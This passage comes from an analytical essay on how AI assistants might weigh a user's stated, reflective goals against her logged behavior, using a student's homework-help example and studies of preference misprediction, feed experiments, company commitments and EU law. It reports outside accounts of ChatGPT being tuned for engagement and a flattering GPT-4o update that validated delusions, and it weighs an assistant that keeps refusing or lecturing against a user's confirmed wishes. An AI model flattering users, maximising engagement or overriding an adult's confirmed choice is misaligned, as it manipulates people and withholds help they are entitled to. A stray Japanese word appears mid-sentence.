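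Thinking harder also changes people's answers. In the feed experiment, people who had been interviewed gave lower ratings even to posts based on their first description. Those who had only read the advice were about 1.36 times as likely to give such posts a higher rating. The interview may have made people fussy, or it may have helped them notice what they didn't want. If endorsement means approval after reflection, the stricter ratings are probably the better evidence. But a company that looked only at average ratings could conclude that the interview had made its feed worse.

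### Approving, predicting and explaining

People can also be honestly wrong about themselves. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) studied when people want an AI to draft an email. They used 16 descriptions of work emails that varied in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the sender's importance, and whether the request was routine. Fifty people who regularly handled work email each saw 15 pairs and picked the email in each pair for which they would rather have a draft, making 750 choices in total. Afterward, they ranked the four factors by how much each had mattered.

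Participants ranked urgency first, but it had no relationship with their choices. The effort a reply would take correlated at 0.597 with how strongly they preferred a draft. The researchers then compared three sets of weights for predicting which email in a pair someone would pick.

| Source of weights | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Routine or new | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
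| People's rankings | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| People's choices | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

The study gives good evidence that people overrated urgency, but weaker evidence of how much a system would lose by relying on what they said. People ranked urgency and effort almost equally, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18, but in the second set of weights, urgency's was a third larger than effort's. The weights in the last row came from the same 750 choices, which probably made them look better than they were. All three sets did only modestly better than chance.

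The mistake grew when people looked back on their choices. About 20% of the explanations they gave while making each choice mentioned urgency or time pressure, but 66% of people mentioned it in the survey at the end. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are more memorable, and that mentioning a deadline sounds more professional than admitting a wish to avoid effort. A delayed review should therefore show people a record of what they did instead of relying on their memory of their reasons.

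The researchers conclude that developers should learn from behavior rather than settings pages. That is reasonable advice for predicting which emails people will want drafted. But the participants explained their choices, and nobody asked whether they approved of them. A manager might pick an AI draft for a difficult message to an employee and still believe she should write such messages herself. Her choices would correctly show that effort drives her wish for help, but not whether she endorses that wish.

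Questions about approval, prediction and explanation therefore need different checks. If the student predicts that she will ask for hints on Monday, her log will show whether she was right. If she explains that she asks for solutions only when a deadline is close, the log can show that she also asks for them when nothing is due. But if she says that hints would be better for her, a request for a solution on Monday doesn't prove her wrong. A designer can instead check whether she gives the same answer a week later, when the question is worded differently, and after she has seen how each kind of help affected her work.

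A user's beliefs about herself still matter, because her approval may depend on them. She might endorse "full solutions when a deadline is close" because she believes this happens twice a month. If the log shows that it happens four nights a week, she should see that figure before she decides. The log can correct her mistaken belief, but it can't replace her judgment about what to endorse.

### Questions for the student

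Her assistant could first ask about the situation in which its reply will matter: "It's 11 p.m. and you paste in a calculus problem due tomorrow. What should the first reply contain?" The options could be a hint, comments on her own attempt, a full solution, "ask me each time" and "something else", in an order that varies between students. The question includes the late hour and the deadline, which she left out of her Sunday remark, and asks what the reply should contain rather than what she expects to request.

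After Friday's quiz, it could show her the week's five problems with the help she received and ask, "For which of these would you want the same kind of help again?" She could then judge particular cases instead of summing up her habits from memory. The list should include the nights when a solution served her well and the time each kind of help took.

Before saving anything, the assistant could show the student a note such as "For calculus homework, give a hint first and a full solution after an attempt", and ask, "Should this guide future replies?" She could answer "yes", "no" or "change it". If she closed the box, the assistant would save nothing. The note covers only calculus homework, so approving it would not change how the assistant helps with her lab reports.

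A leading version of the first question would be "Since you're here to learn, would you like hints instead of having your homework done for you?" The wording implies that a good student would say yes and that the alternative is cheating. She would probably say yes even if she had worked from hints for a month and found them useless. A company that wanted her to keep asking for solutions could write "Would you like to keep getting the fast, complete solutions you rely on?" She might say yes to that too, and neither answer would help anyone decide what to give her on Monday night.

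## When to ask, and what to do when the answer and the log disagree

Even a well-worded question interrupts the student at eleven at night, and she may answer it wrongly. Her assistant should ask only when the answer is likely to improve its replies enough to justify interrupting her. A short calculation, using numbers invented for illustration, can show when that is.

### What an answer is worth

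Suppose there is a 70% chance that the student endorses finished answers to her calculus problems and a 30% chance that she endorses hints. A reply that matches what she endorses is worth 1, and a mismatch is worth −2.

If the assistant acts on the log and gives finished answers, the expected payoff is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.1. Giving hints would yield 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−2) = −1.1, so finished answers are the better guess.

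If she always answered a question about this correctly, every reply would match and the payoff would be 1, so asking would be worth up to 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. If only 80% of her answers are right, following them yields 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4, so asking is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, one-third as much.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Asking raises the chance of a match from *p*, the chance that the guess from the log is right, to *r*, the chance that her answer is right. Turning a mismatch into a match gains 1 plus the cost of a mismatch, *m*. So, as long as *r* is at least as large as *p*:

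value of asking = (*r* − *p*)(1 + *m*)

| Question | Log is right (*p*) | Answer is right (*r*) | Cost of a mismatch (*m*) | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hints or finished answers? | 70% | 80% | 2 | 0.30 |
| Spanish or English? | 99% | 100% | 2 | 0.03 |
| Short or long explanations? | 70% | 80% | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Hints or finished answers, when she taps anything to close the box? | 70% | 65% | 2 | 0 |

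In the last row, following her answer would do worse than following the log, so the assistant should ignore her answer. Asking her would interrupt her without any benefit.

An interruption is easier to justify if one answer can guide many replies. If a question causes her 0.4 in annoyance and its answer is worth 0.3 per problem, it isn't worth asking about a single problem, but an answer that applies equally well to 20 problems is worth 20 × 0.3 = 6. This favors asking her once, on a quiet day, about a whole type of situation.

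Her answer also affects whether the assistant should ask again. If she says "finished answers", which has a 62% chance of happening, the chance that she endorses them rises from 70% to 90%. If she says "hints", the chance that she endorses hints is only 63%, because her answer conflicts with the log. The assistant should still follow her answer, but it is less sure of the right reply than before it asked. A second, equally reliable question would then be worth about 0.5, more than the first, provided the second answer isn't wrong for the same reason as the first. The assistant should therefore ask in a different way, perhaps by showing her the week's problems after Friday's quiz.

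A developer can't get the 70% chance from the log, which records only how often the student asked for finished answers. Estimating it would require both logs and carefully considered answers about preferences from other students. The reliability of answers about preferences is just as hard to measure, because nobody observes endorsed preferences directly.

### Four rules for a disagreement

Suppose that on Sunday the student approves the note "For calculus homework, give a hint first and a full solution after an attempt". On Monday at eleven she pastes in a problem and asks for the full solution.

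The assistant could follow her latest choice. It would then adapt at once if she had changed her mind, and it would give her what she needs on Friday night, when she has solved the problem on paper and wants to check her work. But a tempting request nearly always comes after the plan it breaks, so the assistant would nearly always go along with the habit she has disavowed.

The model could instead follow her stated goal strictly. That would protect her practice on Monday, but on Friday she would get a hint for a problem she has already solved. The model would also hold her to the goal after she has good reason to drop it, and she may copy the solution from somewhere else.

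A third rule blends the two kinds of evidence into one score. Suppose the stated goal has weight *w* and the log has weight 1 − *w*. Finished answers made up 80% of her requests, so they score 0.8 × (1 − *w*), while hints score *w*. Finished answers win every night if *w* is 0.4 (0.48 to 0.40), and hints win every night if *w* is 0.5 (0.50 to 0.40). The blend therefore gives the same result as one of the first two rules, and *w*, which she never sees, determines which. Giving her half a solution would be no better, because she would get neither an early night nor much practice. Averaging makes more sense when both sources are rough measures of the same thing, as when she asks for explanations of 100 words but usually trims them to 150.

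The fourth rule keeps her goal as the default and lets her override it easily. The assistant gives a hint, with a button below it that shows the full solution.

| Rule | She is tired and will regret copying | She wants to check finished work | She has really changed her mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest choice | Solution | Solution | Adapts at once |
| Stated goal | Hint | Hint | Hints until she revises the goal |
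| One blended score | Depends on the weight | Depends on the weight | Adapts slowly |
| Goal with easy override | Hint, unless she taps | Solution after one tap | One extra tap until she revises the goal |

The fourth rule works well here because one of its mistakes is easy to undo. A student who wanted the solution can get it a second after seeing the hint, but a student who wanted the hint can't unread the solution. The first calculation ignored this difference and treated both mistakes as equally bad. Suppose the payoff is 0.8 instead of 1 when a student endorses a finished answer but has to tap past a hint to get it. If she never taps when she endorses hints, starting with a hint yields 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.86, without the assistant asking her anything. That is more than twice the payoff from asking a question she answers correctly 80% of the time.

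But she may well tap when she is tired. If she taps half the times she endorses hints, the payoff falls to 0.41. If she always taps, it is −0.04, slightly worse than following the log. A short wait before the solution appears could help, as with the delays some people faced when they wanted more time on an app they had limited. But it would also annoy her when she only wants to check her work.

The designer must also decide what the assistant learns from the taps. If every tap counts as evidence against her goal, a few bad weeks will erase it, and the fourth rule will have the same effect as the first. A better design keeps the goal, shows her on a Sunday that she overrode it on nine of 12 nights, and asks whether she still wants it. She might keep it, drop it, or limit it to the nights before a quiz.

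### Stakes and reversibility

High stakes can justify a question even when the log is nearly always right. Suppose a personal agent is 95% sure that its user wants it to cancel a hotel booking, but a wrongful cancellation would do 50 times as much harm as a correct one would do good. By the formula, a perfectly reliable answer is worth 0.05 × 51 = 2.55, so the agent should ask. If it were only sorting her restaurant suggestions by price, it could do so without asking and let her change the order.

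The risk of irreversible harm can also count against enforcing a goal. Someone may ask an agent to hide her work email at weekends and then hear on a Saturday that a colleague is in trouble. Showing her the email unnecessarily would take up part of her evening, but refusing when she needs it may leave harm she can't repair on Monday. The more harm a mistaken refusal could do, the easier the goal should be to override.

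### When help with self-control becomes paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for her own good without her consent. A critic could say that the student is an adult, that her homework and sleep are her own business, and that an assistant should give her what she asks for.

One reply is that she wrote the goal herself, and the assistant is only reminding her of it. The critic can answer that she また made Monday's request, and philosophers disagree about which of the two has authority. The fourth rule avoids having to settle this, because the assistant reminds her of Sunday's goal first but still gives her the solution on Monday if she wants it.

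Another reply is that no design is neutral. An assistant that gives full solutions by default also steers her, as does one that learns from her late-night requests. This is true, and it gives designers a reason to choose the default carefully, but it doesn't justify making the default hard to change.

The critic has a better case when the student has never stated a goal. The calculation favored starting with a hint even then, but it assumed that a mismatch does twice as much harm as a match does good, and that ratio was the designer's guess at how much practice matters to her. Most students in the example endorse finished answers, and each would have to tap past a hint for the sake of those who don't. A maker could reasonably offer everyone the choice once, but imposing hints on someone because her log suggests that she lacks discipline would be paternalistic.

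How the assistant helps also matters. Claiming that it couldn't solve the problem would deceive her, even if this served her own goal. If it explained the value of effort every night before showing her the solution, she could fairly object to the lecture. Once she has been reminded of her goal and confirmed that she wants the solution anyway, the assistant should not keep refusing.

A lock the student requests herself is a harder case. If she asks on Sunday for full solutions to be unavailable until Friday, she has consented in advance, as with any commitment device, but the assistant would still be refusing an adult something harmless if she asked for a solution on Monday. Honoring the lock seems reasonable if it covers only calculus, ends on a date she chose, and has an exit she agreed to beforehand, such as a half-hour wait. A teacher's ban on copied homework is different because it is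 a condition of the course and also protects her classmates.

### The case for following behavior

The best argument for following behavior is that when people act, they know things they didn't know when they planned. On Monday the student knows how tired she is, how hard the problem has turned out to be and what else is due, all of which she could only guess on Sunday. An assistant that favors her Sunday remark over her Monday behavior may be choosing a poor forecast over good information.

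Behavior also limits what a company can claim its users want. A company free to downplay what people do could defend almost any product as what they really want, especially since the wording of a survey can change the answers. And since few people use controls, a system that waited for instructions would leave most users with the company's default.

People also come back to feeds that learn from what they do. Several companies told Cunningham and colleagues that users kept on roughly chronological feeds for long periods spent substantially less time on the platform and returned less often, and that these effects lasted for months or years. In 2020 experiments, such feeds cut time spent by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. They also raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, so ignoring behavior doesn't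 automatically produce a better feed.

Those comparisons don't isolate the effect of following behavior, because the companies' usual rankings also include many other terms, some of which demote low-quality posts. But they are a good reason to start from behavior when a person has stated no goal, knows her options and feels the results of her choices quickly.

The student's case is different. If she still chooses hints every Sunday after weeks of seeing how her Mondays go, her plan is now an informed forecast. The worry about companies speaking for their users also applies much less to a goal she approved herself and can delete.

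### What long-run tests reveal about incentives

A company might have a commercial reason to serve people's considered wishes if ignoring them eventually drove people away. Short tests can't show whether that happens. According to Cunningham and colleagues, companies typically decide whether to launch a change after experiments of one to two weeks. Some also keep a random group of users without the new features, often for six to 12 months, and compare them with everyone else.

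Facebook ran a test of this kind on its quality terms, the parts of the ranking formula that score a post regardless of who is viewing it. It removed some of these terms for a random group of users. Removing the terms aimed at clickbait and at pages built mainly to show ads had the largest effects. After one month, users in this group were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users.

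YouTube saw the reverse pattern when it lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above the comparison group's. A manager judging the change at three weeks would probably have canceled it.

Both results suggest that people tire of some content that holds their attention at first, so a company that waits for long-term results has more reason to remove it. But the evidence is limited. Cunningham and colleagues take the two-year Facebook result and the YouTube figures from books, and they don't say how large Facebook's eventual decline was. Companies may also be more willing to talk about cases in which quality turned out to benefit them.

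Retention, meaning whether people keep coming back, doesn't show endorsement either. A two-year test would count a lasting habit as a success, and it would count hints as a failure if they left the student needing her assistant less often. The method that inferred what users value from their return visits has the same problem.

One remedy is to ask both groups at the end of a long test whether they are glad of what they got, but even a very large survey may not detect a difference. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a change meant to promote "meaningful social interaction", including a group that had gone six months without it, and found no difference in general well-being. A narrower question, such as whether people got the kind of help they had hoped for, might be more likely to detect one.

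### What developers have committed to

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses in training, describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. It defines acceptable reliance as the kind a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code, for example, may not want to learn how to write it. According to the document, the situation is different if the person has said she wants to improve her own abilities, as the student did on Sunday.

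In the document, Askell and colleagues ask Claude to attend to a user's immediate desires, deeper goals and long-term wellbeing. Claude should not flatter her or encourage excessive engagement, and should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. But they also want Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives, and they count paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concern but should still try to fix it her way.

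Under these principles, it seems Claude should mention her goal on Monday night, perhaps with a hint, and then give her the solution if she still wants it. This is close to a default with an easy override, but the document contains no such rule and leaves the balance to Claude's judgment. Claude should ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but she has clearly asked for a solution. The principles also help only if Claude has a memory of her Sunday remark. A company that builds a tutoring service on Claude could avoid the problem by instructing it to give hints first, since the document lets such companies restrict Claude's default behavior.

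Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behavior might not always match these ideals, so the constitution is good evidence of Anthropic's aims but not of how often Claude achieves them.

OpenAI writes in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It adds that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. The company also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign of usefulness, and expects people who get real help to subscribe for the long term.

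The two measures can conflict, but the student would count as a success on both, because she came for a finished solution on Monday, got one in a minute and returned on Tuesday. OpenAI also says it is working on measuring long-term usefulness, not just whether people liked an answer in the moment. Such a measure could detect her problem if it took account of what she had hoped to learn.

In the same announcement, OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions and promised that ChatGPT would help people think through questions such as whether to leave a partner, without giving an answer. Both features offer a chance to reflect, but neither depends on what the user has said she wants. A break reminder also would not reach the student, whose sessions are short.

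Outside reporting describes the company's priorities less favorably. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarizes a New York Times investigation, which reported that OpenAI had optimized the chatbot to get people to use it more. OpenAI's own announcement says the company has changed how it uses feedback since it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update. Neither account shows how much weight OpenAI now gives to people coming back when that conflicts with their longer-term goals.

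### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. A user can therefore choose a feed that doesn't use her log, but the law doesn't require the personalized version to follow what she endorses.

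The Act also bans platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate people. *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), on the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, explains that the ban covers only online platforms and excludes practices that fall under older consumer and data-protection law.

Explicit rules on addictive design are still proposals. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, identify two European Commission proposals from late 2026, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act, as the first EU legislative texts to use the term in their operative provisions. The Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) dates from November 11. When the proposal appeared, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, had not yet taken positions on it. Its rules would apply 12 months after it entered into force.

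Article 17 of that proposal covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks that reward daily use, and certain interactions with AI. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, explains that the article would mostly require companies to provide an off switch. The Commission considered turning such features off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and people's experience of the services. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that an off switch leaves too much of the work to users. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in, though people who answer such consultations are rarely typical of the public.

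The objection is strong because few people change settings, as with Meta's option to hide like counts. An off switch would mainly help people who already know they want to stop and are willing to look for the switch.

The proposal would also treat continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", according to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. Regulators could then more easily challenge an unfair practice that keeps someone scrolling without selling her anything. The proposal's ban on manipulative interfaces would apply to any business with an online interface, which should include the maker of the student's assistant. The ban would prohibit the maker from tricking her into abandoning her Sunday goal. However, letting her switch off streaks or scrolling would not make the assistant offer her a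 hint.
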